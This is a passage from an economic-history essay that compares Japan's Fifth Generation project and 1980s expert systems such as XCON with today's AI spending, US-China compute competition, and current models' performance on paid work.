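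To get parallelism, ICOT also gave up Prolog's automatic search for answers, one of the main attractions of logic programming. When several rules fit the same goal, Prolog can try one and return to the others later. On a parallel machine, that would mean undoing results that other processors had already used. In the new language, each rule therefore begins with a test, called a guard. The processor chooses a rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the others. Programmers who needed a search had to write it themselves.

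### Speed: the target and the prototypes

The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). One inference is roughly one application of a rule to a goal, as in step 2 above. A typical workstation of the time ran at about 100,000 LIPS. The project aimed to build a prototype with 1,000 processors that would reach between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS.

ICOT produced five models of its parallel inference machine, or PIM. Ray reports that the three largest shown at the final conference in June 1992 had 256 processors each. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists 512 for the largest model, PIM/p, so ICOT probably either enlarged it later or exhibited only half of it.

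Furukawa's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how fast these machines were. He expected one circuit board to reach about 20 million LIPS by 2000, a hundred times the speed of PIM. Each PIM processor took up one board, so if he was comparing board with board, one processor ran at about 200,000 LIPS. At that speed, 512 processors could reach about 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the target range, if none ever had to wait for another. Furukawa thought a single large cabinet might reach 1 billion LIPS by 2000.

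ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* calls the result the fastest symbol-processing machine. The claim may well have been true, but few other laboratories were building computers for that purpose.

### What Japan spent

Published figures for the project's cost range from about $320 million to $417 million, mostly because of exchange rates. A dollar bought about 240 yen in the early 1980s and fewer than 130 in 1992, so the same amount of yen converts to many more dollars at the later rate. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts the entire budget at 130 yen to the dollar. The lowest figure covers two more years but uses a rate of about 178.

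Furukawa puts the budget at about ¥8 billion for 1982 to 1984, ¥22 billion for 1985 to 1988, ¥21 billion for 1989 to 1991, and ¥3.6 billion for 1992. Converted at each year's average exchange rate, the total is about $350 million, which is probably the fairest figure for the project's cost in the dollars of the time.

| Published or calculated total | Period | Yen per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million (Ishikawa) | 1982–92 | 130 |
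| ¥57 billion, or about $320 million | 1982–94, including the follow-on work | 178 |
| $400 million (*New York Times*, June 1992) | Probably the ¥51 billion budgeted up to March 1992 | About 127 |
| ¥54.6 billion, or about $350 million | 1982–92 | Each year's own rate |

None of these sums was large for the computer industry. IBM alone spent at least $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982, or about ¥370 billion, nearly seven times what the Fifth Generation project cost over eleven years. The project's annual funding peaked at about ¥7 billion in 1991, when Japan's electronics and communications manufacturers were spending over ¥2,000 billion a year on research. MITI had also spent more on an earlier effort, giving manufacturers ¥70.3 billion between 1972 and 1976 to help them match IBM's mainframes. The Fifth Generation was financially a modest side bet, and foreigners could infer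 little from its funding about how confident Japan was.

### How the alarm spread

Other countries reacted as they did because of the scale of Japan's ambitions and its record in cars, consumer electronics and memory chips. The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven later evaluated the project for its organisers. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he recalls that government delegations concluded from the 1981 conference that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computers.

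Feigenbaum and McCorduck took the same warning to American readers in 1983 with *The Fifth Generation*. Two companies Feigenbaum had co-founded, Teknowledge and the company later named IntelliCorp, stood to gain if the United States decided it was in a race to build expert systems. That interest doesn't make the book dishonest, but readers who took it as neutral evidence about Japan overlooked the conflict.

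DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, at $1 billion over ten years, cost nearly three times as much as the Japanese project. American companies funded the MCC consortium themselves. The $500 million and 400 researchers that Haigh gives for MCC's Cyc project almost certainly belong to the whole consortium. Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, wrote in 1995 that building it had taken a person-century of effort since 1984, or about nine people at a time. Spread over ten years, Haigh's totals come to $125,000 per researcher a year, a plausible cost for an entire industrial laboratory.

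Britain's Alvey programme ran for five years from 1983 and cost £350 million (roughly $500 million at the time), of which the government paid £200 million. The European Community started ESPRIT in 1984 with about 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) for its first phase, half of it public money. All four programmes cost more than the Japanese project that had helped to prompt them. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the Western programmes also covered chips, software engineering and other subjects that Japan paid for separately. Ray cites a count of some 20 other national programmes that followed the Japanese announcement.

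Western officials also copied Japan in the mistaken belief that its firms had caught up with IBM by pooling their research. Ray shows that the firms shared little. In a project on fast computers that began in 1966, they produced 39 patents, and no two companies worked together on any of them. In the celebrated microchip project of 1976 to 1980, most of the work took place in laboratories that the companies controlled, and they held less than a fifth of the patents jointly.

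Alvey's organisers expected real sharing between partners. They withheld government money until all the partners in a project had signed an agreement on who would own the results, which often caused long delays. The programme brought British companies and universities closer together, but its official evaluators found that Britain's competitiveness in information technology had declined while it ran, and that major firms had passed into foreign ownership. Fujitsu took over ICL, the largest British computer maker, in 1990.

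Copying a rival for poor reasons can still turn out well. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, agree that Western governments acted more on the perceived success of Japan's policies than on economic theory. But in data on individual Japanese firms, they found that those that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because knowledge spread between members. Western officials may have expected too much in hoping that joint research would rescue a national industry, even if they were right that it helps.

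Japan had itself reacted to a rumour about a rival in the 1970s. The case for the microchip project rested partly on a report that IBM was planning a radically new "future system". IBM abandoned that plan in 1975, yet the Japanese project went ahead and helped its members to become world leaders in chips. The rumour only added urgency, and the project succeeded because it had clear technical goals that suited each company's business.

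### Failure, or basic research?

In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the Fifth Generation project was "fizzling to a close", in an article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The newspaper judged that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said people had once criticised him for being too reckless and now criticised him for failing to reach such grand goals.

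The manufacturers' behaviour supports the newspaper's view. NEC officially remained a keen member, but Ray, citing the magazine *Nikkei Business*, reports that the company left its logo off the equipment it showed in 1992 to avoid being publicly associated with the project. Outsiders couldn't easily use the project's software, since most of it ran only on ICOT's own machines. The follow-on project existed largely to make it run on ordinary Unix computers.

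The economists Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, think the critics applied the wrong test, because stronger industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". They say the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community, and that it succeeded. In a later article written with Odagiri, *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri 1997), they are more guarded. They find that the project's most important benefit was spreading new knowledge, and that lending researchers to a temporary institute worked well in a country where researchers seldom changed jobs. But they doubt that the project is a model for later ones. Because of the shared authorship, the 1997 article isn't independent support for the 1996 view.

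Japan's 1981 plan contradicts the word "never". JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) promised that the project would help Japan's computer industry develop more creative technology and give the country "a means of bargaining power". JIPDEC also hoped that the new computers would raise productivity in farming, distribution and public services, save energy, and help care for an ageing population.

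Still, research was one of the project's aims from the start. JIPDEC wrote in 1981 that Japan no longer needed to chase more developed countries and had a duty to invest in leading technology, and it listed testing new kinds of research organisation among the project's purposes. MITI's advisers made similar arguments in a June 1981 report, which called for more work on basic and leading-edge technology and for a contribution to the spread of computing worldwide, according to *通商産業政策（1980～2000年）の概要 （7） 機械情報産業政策* (河村 and 武田, 2014), a summary of the ministry's official history. So Japan had both research and commercial aims, and its officials put more weight on the research when the commercial results failed to appear.

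The project's record on its technical promises is poor. JIPDEC expected fifth-generation systems to be in wide use in the 1990s and to take in speech and pictures, converse in everyday language, translate, learn, and write programs from a plain description of what the user wanted. ICOT wrote experimental programs for legal reasoning, theorem proving, genetics and language, and its hardware may have barely reached the lower speed target with half the planned processors. But nothing ICOT built could do most of what the 1981 plan described.

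The foreign scientists who evaluated the project in 1992 were much kinder. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged it "an outstanding success", citing the large gains from parallel processing and the use of logic to design hardware and software together. Bibel disclosed that he had known the project's leaders since 1979 and had given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference. Such ties were typical of the group. The organisers' *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* says that they expected to hear from overseas scientists "who have cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project". These evaluators were well qualified to judge the computer science, but not well placed to judge whether Japan should have spent the money elsewhere. Even so, another evaluation, *Report on FGCS Project*, raises the possibility that ICOT had not tried hard enough to win the manufacturers'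 real support.

As with expert systems, whether the project was a misallocation depends on the year. In 1982 it was a cheap attempt at a hard problem, and it trained a generation of engineers. By the mid-1980s the case for it was weaker. Ray quotes a March 1992 article in *Nature*, which argued that neural networks and the massively parallel computers of Thinking Machines already looked more promising at that point, but MITI carried on because it had promised the Ministry of Finance a machine with about a thousand processors. Those two examples also show how hard it was to choose an alternative. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection two years after the article appeared, and neural networks took decades to justify the confidence. The better criticism is that MITI had left itself no way to change course. MITI seems to have agreed, because it planned to try several approaches in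 its next ten-year computing programme and choose between them halfway through.

Foreign governments had less excuse for treating the project as evidence that reasoning computers would work. They could see in 1982 that MITI had no working prototype and that the companies were not contributing money. MITI also had reasons to start the project whether or not the technology was ready, since it needed a new role after catching up with IBM and wanted to answer complaints that Japan only copied.

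### China in Japan's place

American companies and officials now cite competition with China as a reason to spend on AI. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres in the United States, and OpenAI promised that the project would "secure American leadership in AI". The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. As with Feigenbaum in 1983, some of the people describing the race run companies that would benefit from public support for it.

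Others cite the same rivalry to argue for export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, can't catch up with Nvidia, and that the United States should therefore keep its controls on chip exports. By its estimate, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. On this view, restricting China's supply protects the American lead, so the rivalry is as much a reason to control exports as to build more data centres.

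Much better evidence of a rival's lead is available today than governments had in 1982. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite images and measured the cooling equipment on the roofs. From the heat this equipment could remove, they estimated that four buildings could supply their computers with 286 megawatts. They concluded that three of the four were running, based on signs such as vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades.

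They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger holds about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even at the top of that range Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much capacity.

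A single site could mislead if China spread its chips more widely than the United States does. National figures also show the United States ahead, though by a smaller margin. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total capacity at the end of 2025.

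The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundredfold increase from just 1 percent of Nvidia's output would match Nvidia. Both organisations agree that Huawei is far behind, but the Council describes a larger gap than Epoch AI does.

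China is nevertheless building on a scale that the Fifth Generation never approached. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of that one site at $6.4 billion so far and projects $13.3 billion by early 2028. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at another data centre. Even if each chip equalled an H100, that data centre would have about a seventh of Colossus 2's current capacity.

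### Where the comparison with Japan holds

In both periods, the people closest to the rival's effort were less confident in it than the foreigners who feared it. Japan's manufacturers did not put their own money into the Fifth Generation. *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (eWeek, January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States. They may have had reasons to sound modest, such as avoiding tighter export controls. But the Japanese manufacturers also had their own interests in 1982, and their doubts proved more accurate than Western alarm.

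Western programmes of the 1980s each cost more than the Japanese project, and the United States now has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. An attempt to match the rival cannot explain the spending in either case.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the Fifth Generation was only a plan when it caused alarm, whereas Chinese companies already sell capable models. American businesses use some of these models to cut their bills. The Chinese companies' revenue is still small, and Epoch AI estimates that the six leading firms take in about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But their models already show that their approach works, which people should have questioned in ICOT's case.

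It also fails because China's low capacity doesn't show a lack of confidence. American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the chips they want. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unreliable and badly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Japan's companies in 1982 could have spent more on the Fifth Generation and chose not to, whereas Chinese companies might well spend more if they could, so their spending is a poor measure of their confidence.

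An American investor can learn only a limited amount from Chinese firms' spending, for a different reason. In the 1980s Western governments thought Japan might have seen something they had missed. Chinese firms today are largely following a course that American companies set, running similar kinds of model on similar kinds of chip. An American company that cites China's data centres as proof that its own are a good idea is therefore partly citing its own earlier decision.

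That leaves the fear that China will reach the most powerful AI first, which doesn't depend on China's judgement being good. If such systems would give one country a lasting military advantage, a government could reasonably pay for a lead even if the investment loses money. It would still need to ask how large a lead it requires, and how much another data centre adds when the country already has several times its rival's capacity. A government that is well ahead can also accept some delay, for instance to make its systems safer, which it could not do if the two sides were level.

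This argument is weaker for a shareholder than for a government. National security is worth a great deal to a country, but an AI company earns money from it only if the government signs a contract. A strong Chinese competitor would also push prices down, because businesses can switch models easily. Better Chinese models may therefore strengthen the case for public spending, but they will make it harder for private investors to get their money back.

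## Do the products do useful work? Expert systems and today's models

Investors in AI get their money back only if customers keep paying, which customers do only if a product is worth more to them than it costs. In the 1980s, much of the evidence that expert systems were worth their cost came from one program, XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check orders for its computers. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. XCON worked and probably saved DEC a lot of money, but most of the companies that tried to follow DEC's example benefited much less.

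### How XCON came to work

DEC let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 computer included about 90 of some 420 components. Many orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that wouldn't work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and gave instructions to the technicians who assembled the machine. The editors had become a bottleneck, and DEC had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for the job.

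John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, the Yale professor who described an AI winter) first visited DEC about the problem in December 1978. According to his *The Formative Years* (1981), the manager in charge didn't believe in the idea enough to fund it, so McDermott offered to build a prototype first. The prototype had about 250 rules and took three person-months. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules, because the special cases needed twice as many as the basic task. McDermott's *R1* (1980) lists 772 rules, of which 480 were about configuring computers and the rest were general rules the program needed to use them. Historians usually give the figure for the first release as 480, which leaves out the general rules.

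That autumn six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC started using it in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90 percent of orders right soon. But from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong data about a component, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the order as typed in, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. Only the first three were XCON's fault, so it was probably getting about a quarter of the orders wrong. The 50 test orders had covered a tiny fraction of what customers could ask for.

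DEC could tolerate this because a technical editor still checked the output, and XCON improved. McDermott's choice of which computer to start with also helped. He nearly began with the older PDP-11 range, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. Companies that read about XCON's success were reading about a program built for an unusually well-chosen problem.

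### Why upkeep grew

XCON gained rules as DEC released new products and gave the program more to do. *R1 And Beyond*, a 1985 account by the DEC engineer Polit, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) continue McDermott's count of the rules.

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | McDermott demonstrated the prototype |
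| September 1979 | About 750 | He had added the special cases |
| June 1980 | About 500 | Carnegie Mellon had rewritten the program |
| December 1980 | About 850 | It could also plan the layout of a customer's computer room |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 | DEC's own staff took over the upkeep |
| 1985 | 2,500 | It handled every VAX-11 model made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules were changing each year |

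Half of 6,200 is 3,100 rules a year, or about 60 a week. Some of those changes would have been trivial, but others would have affected rules that nobody meant to touch. A simplified, invented example shows how:

1. Rule A puts any circuit board into the next free slot.
2. Rule B is for boards that connect to terminals. It reserves space on a panel for the board's sockets, then puts the board into a slot.
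3. Rule C works out the length of a terminal board's cable from its position on the panel.

Rules A and B both fit a terminal board. When one rule had all of another's conditions plus at least one more, XCON's language chose the more specific rule, so it would choose B. Suppose DEC introduces a terminal board that needs no panel. An engineer writes rule D for it, with one more condition than B so that D takes priority. The new board goes into the correct slot, but rule C still requires a panel position. There is none, so the order goes out without a cable. The engineer has to find rule C and change it too.

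McDermott's 1980 paper measured how closely the rules depended on one another. On average, three rules could fire immediately before any given rule and three immediately after it. That makes about 2,000 links among the 666 rules he counted, which excluded those that only produced the output. If the average had stayed at three, 6,200 rules would have had about 18,600 links. The number of pairs that could conflict grows much faster, from about 300,000 among 772 rules to 19 million among 6,200. Most of these pairs never interacted, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, but anyone changing a rule had to know which ones did, and that was hard to tell from the rules themselves. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor identify this as a major problem of large systems and say that programmers usually didn't specify what each rule was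 for.

Adding rules one at a time also left clutter. The 1980 rewrite took about four person-months and removed a third of the rules, even though the new version could do more. McDermott expected more rewrites. In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that DEC was writing a successor in a new language.

This work needed specialists. DEC had 12 people supporting XCON by the end of 1980, and its programmers took about three months to learn the language. Polit reports that the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain the program alone. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To train specialists, DEC set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

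### What was left of the saving

DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Haigh repeats the figure in Communications of the ACM without giving a source. Time put the saving from XCON alone at $25 million. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Haigh takes that number from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a paper by members of DEC's team.

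Neither source gives their pay. If each of them earned $50,000 a year, and benefits, offices and computers doubled the cost to $100,000, upkeep would have been $5.9 million a year. With a salary of $75,000 and the same doubling, it would have been about $8.9 million.

| Claimed yearly saving | Left after upkeep at $100,000 a person | Left after upkeep at $150,000 a person |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $34 million | $31 million |
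| $25 million | $19 million | $16 million |

XCON's reported savings easily exceed its upkeep. At the lower staff cost, upkeep would cancel out the $40 million only if DEC had exaggerated that figure almost sevenfold. The calculation slightly overstates upkeep, since some of the 59 people looked after other systems, whose savings it leaves out. But it also omits the cost of building XCON and of the people who supplied its data and checked its output. In its 1985 market-research report *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, INPUT doubted that anyone had ever worked out the development cost.

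INPUT also questioned the comparison used to calculate the saving. IBM had more orders and a more complex product line than DEC, yet it checked its orders without an expert system. If DEC could have done the same, XCON's benefit was its advantage over a good conventional program, which would be much smaller than its advantage over checking by hand. DEC's failed attempts suggest this wasn't easy, but IBM's success should have made other companies wonder whether they needed an expert system.

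Size mattered even more for a company thinking of copying DEC. The saving depends on how many orders a company handles, while the upkeep depends mostly on how many products it has and how often they change. A manufacturer with products as complicated as DEC's but a tenth of the orders might save $4 million a year with a program that worked just as well. If it still needed the same 59 people to maintain the program, at $5.9 million, it would lose nearly $2 million a year.

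The other well-known successes also involved a very large number of similar decisions. American Express used an expert system called Authorizer's Assistant to help decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. Phillips reports that the first prototype had 520 rules and took six months, and that productivity savings alone gave American Express a return of 45 to 67 percent a year. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a United Airlines speaker claimed at a 1984 conference that a system for pricing flights earned the airline over $100 million a year. The writer assumed at the time that the speaker had misspoken, so that figure deserves little weight.

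XCON's success persuaded so many people partly because they heard so little about the failures. If 20 companies try something that has a 10 percent chance of working, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds. Someone who reads only about a success can't tell whether the odds were 10 percent or 90 percent. XCON was also easy to understand and came with a large dollar figure, and Haigh found it in almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems.

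By 1985, anyone deciding whether to copy DEC could already read about the warning signs, which were the growing rule count and the need for rare specialists. INPUT read Polit's account and called its emphasis on maintenance "ominous". This was a judgement rather than a measurement, as INPUT described its method as talking to knowledgeable people and reaching conclusions intuitively.

### Selling tools without the knowledge

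The best-known software companies mostly sold "shells". A shell was an expert system with its rules taken out, leaving the inference engine and some tools for adding new rules. This made sense to the founders, many of them academics, because they had built what a computer scientist would consider the hard part. But someone still had to supply the rules and keep them up to date, which was the hard part for the customer.

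A customer could spend about $120,000 on an expert system before writing any rules. INPUT's 1985 price list gives $60,000 for KEE, IntelliCorp's shell, and $59,000 to $84,000 for the Symbolics computer that could run it. Thomas Martin, who ran the AI programme at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, said that people had "vastly underrated" the training needed, according to an engineers' newspaper article reproduced in *Re: Symbolics stock* (Horton, 1988).

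Customers who got stuck needed consultants, and the software companies ended up supplying them. IntelliCorp's own engineers built most of the successful systems written in KEE or worked closely with the customers who did. At Carnegie Group, another of the four leading firms, custom work made up 90 percent of revenue in 1986. At a third, Inference, the consulting unit earned all the profit between 1988 and 1990. Customers were clearly willing to pay for a working system. But the venture investors had paid for a business that sold copies of a program, which cost almost nothing to make, and a consulting business can grow only by hiring more people.

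Many finished systems then failed to reach daily use because they couldn't easily get at a company's data. Many of the expert systems used Lisp, while most corporate databases and programs used other languages. The customer's computer department often had to write the connecting software itself, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. Without that software, someone had to retype information the company already held and update it in two places.

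Teknowledge had nearly all of these problems. Twenty researchers, most of them from Stanford, founded it in 1981, and it spent its first year mainly on consulting. In 1984 it launched M.1, a shell for personal computers, at a price of about $12,000. The sales staff demonstrated M.1 with a program that chose a wine to go with a meal, which didn't impress corporate buyers. General Motors still paid $3 million for 11 percent of Teknowledge that year, valuing the company at about $27 million. Procter & Gamble and others followed.

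In the second half of 1985, services brought in half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter. The company went public in March 1986 at $13 a share, or 81 times its annualised operating earnings, so investors were paying for very fast growth from what was mostly a consultancy. Teknowledge's more powerful shell, S.1, was incompatible with the cheaper M.1, so customers who outgrew M.1 had to start again. The company saw early that customers wanted software written in C rather than Lisp and announced the switch at the end of 1985, but by 1988 a rival was selling a shell for $99. That year Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million, and around the end of the year it merged with a maker of factory computer systems.

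Teknowledge's customers and investors included some of the largest companies in America. But a company that buys an expert-system shell has only decided to try the technology, and it won't buy another if the trial fails. In the mid-1980s, a supplier's sales looked much the same whether its customers were succeeding with the technology or giving up on it.

### Forecasts against sales

Forecasters seem to have expected sales to keep climbing steadily after those early purchases. To reach the $800 million forecast for 1990, expert-system sales would have had to grow about 61 percent every year from 1985. Measured against the actual revenue that Phillips gives, the lowest 1986 forecast for the whole AI market, from the magazine *Financial World*, was about five times too high, and the highest, from Arthur D. Little, was about 30 times too high.

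Arthur D. Little became less optimistic within two years. In the May 1988 article that Horton reproduces, Martin says AI was "clearly not the broadly based technology people thought it was". The firm had an AI consulting practice, so it stood to benefit if clients believed in a large market. Its forecast was six times that of *Financial World*, and readers should have concluded from so wide a gap that nobody had a reliable way to estimate demand.

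### Current models on paid work

In 1985, companies relied on XCON's reputation partly because it was so expensive to find out for themselves whether an expert system would work. Today a company can try a model on some of its own work and see the result the same day. Researchers can also run such trials on a large scale, which nobody did for expert systems.

The Remote Labor Index is one of the most demanding tests. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It uses 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent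 at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on about 21 percent.

A model that succeeds 41 percent of the time can already save money, depending on how much it costs to spot the failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an attempt by the model costs $5, and checking the result takes $30 of someone's time. The client tries the model first and hires the freelancer whenever it fails.

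| Success rate | Model and checking | Average spent on freelancers | Total per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model used | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 2.5% | $35 | $195 | $230 |
| 21% | $35 | $158 | $193 |
| 41.3% | $35 | $117 | $152 |

At these invented prices, the October 2025 model wastes the client's money, and Fable 5.2 saves almost a quarter. A model breaks even at a success rate of 17.5 percent. If checking cost $80 instead of $30, even Fable 5.2 would lose money. Small changes in quality or the cost of checking can therefore decide whether a product is worth buying, which may be why people who try the same models disagree strongly.

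The research group Epoch AI reported less favourable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded their output by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against the employee standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

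The two results are compatible. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that a client could describe in full and hand to a stranger, and leaves out work that needs conversation with the client or a team. Epoch AI compared the models with permanent staff, on tasks that depend more on judging what matters to the organisation. The staff were grading their own possible replacement, which might have made them strict. An average of 82 percent with no passes is of limited use, because someone competent still has to find the other 18 percent. DEC's technical editors were in the same position in 1980, when XCON got about three quarters of its orders right and the editors had to check every order.

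### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

Critics of the present boom often say that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots fail. Senator repeats the claim in his comparison with expert systems, alongside a Stanford figure that 78 percent of organisations use AI for at least one purpose. The 95 percent figure comes from Challapally and colleagues' *The GenAI Divide* (July 2025), a report from Project NANDA at MIT. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

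Their own numbers don't support the popular version. Sixty percent of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into use with a marked and lasting benefit. The other 95 percent includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among all organisations that ran one, the failure rate was 75 percent. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better: 50 percent of organisations had piloted one and 40 percent had adopted one, a success rate of 80 percent.

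The researchers also relied on what people told them rather than on company accounts, and people at four conferences aren't a representative sample of business. A pilot could save time even if a manager couldn't find the effect in profits within a few months. Project NANDA itself develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends systems of that general kind as the remedy.

By contrast, in a later Wharton School survey, *Accountable Acceleration* (October 2025), about three quarters of roughly 800 business leaders said they were already getting a positive return on generative AI. This result calls for caution too, because many of them were judging purchases they had approved. The two surveys mostly show that the answer depends heavily on who is asked and what counts as success.

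Even a true failure rate of 95 percent wouldn't show that the pilots were a bad investment, because one large success can pay for many failures. The figure is also old, since the interviews took place in the first half of 2025, before the best agent could complete even 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The finding that special-purpose tools did worse than general chatbots probably transfers best. The researchers blamed tools that didn't fit into existing work and didn't improve with use, and expert-system shells had similar problems.

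### National productivity

If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That is near the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range of the past two years. The economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, but Axios attributed part of the upward revision in that figure to investment in the AI build-out, and building a data centre adds to national output whether or not anyone gets useful work out of it.

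These figures rule out a very large gain so far, but a moderate one could easily be hidden in them. If AI halved the time needed for tasks that take up 5 percent of working hours, output per hour would rise by about 2.6 percent. Spread over three years, that is less than one percentage point a year, and the official figure often moves by more than that for other reasons. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s.

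According to Senator, good tools can have small effects because, like many expert systems, they deal with only a small part of a professional's job. If diagnosis takes a tenth of a doctor's day, even a program that diagnoses perfectly and instantly saves at most that tenth, and less if the doctor checks its answers. Current models can help with many more parts of a job, so the most time they could save is greater.

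### Which of the old limits remain

Upkeep has changed the most. The maker of a general model trains it once and spreads the cost over all its customers, so the small manufacturer in the earlier example no longer needs 59 specialists to maintain thousands of rules. It still needs people to connect the model to its order records, keep the product information current, and retest everything when a new version of the model comes out. They need to know the company's products, but they don't need a year's training in an obscure language. Models can also write much of the connecting software that customers in the 1980s had to pay Lisp programmers to write.

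Today's models are still brittle, but in a different way. INPUT complained that expert systems failed near the edge of their narrow subject and couldn't recognise that they had reached it. XCON couldn't use general knowledge to reason about a component it had no rule for. A current model can read a description of a part it has never seen and make a sensible attempt to fit it into an order. But it is still a poor judge of its own mistakes, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. INPUT's warning to buyers of expert systems, that "they may not work, and you may not know it", still applies. Errors can even be harder to find now, because an expert system could print the rules it had used, while a language model's knowledge is spread across a huge number of weights that, as Senator points out, people can hardly examine.

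Expert systems also couldn't learn from experience. XCON made the same mistake every time until somebody edited its rules. A customer's corrections don't usually change a current model's weights either, but the model can follow notes and documents the customer supplies with each task. Correcting it may take one sentence in plain English, whereas DEC's engineers had to write a rule and test the rules around it. The customer still has to keep those notes, and once there are several hundred, they may begin to contradict one another.

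## Does specialised hardware keep its value? Lisp machines and AI data centres

A product can satisfy its users even if the hardware behind it loses value too fast to be profitable. Symbolics, the leading maker of Lisp machines, had devoted customers, but its product revenue fell 45 percent between fiscal 1986 and 1988. Companies are now spending far more on data centres full of AI chips, and whether they get their money back depends partly on how long those chips stay worth running.

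### What a Lisp machine did better

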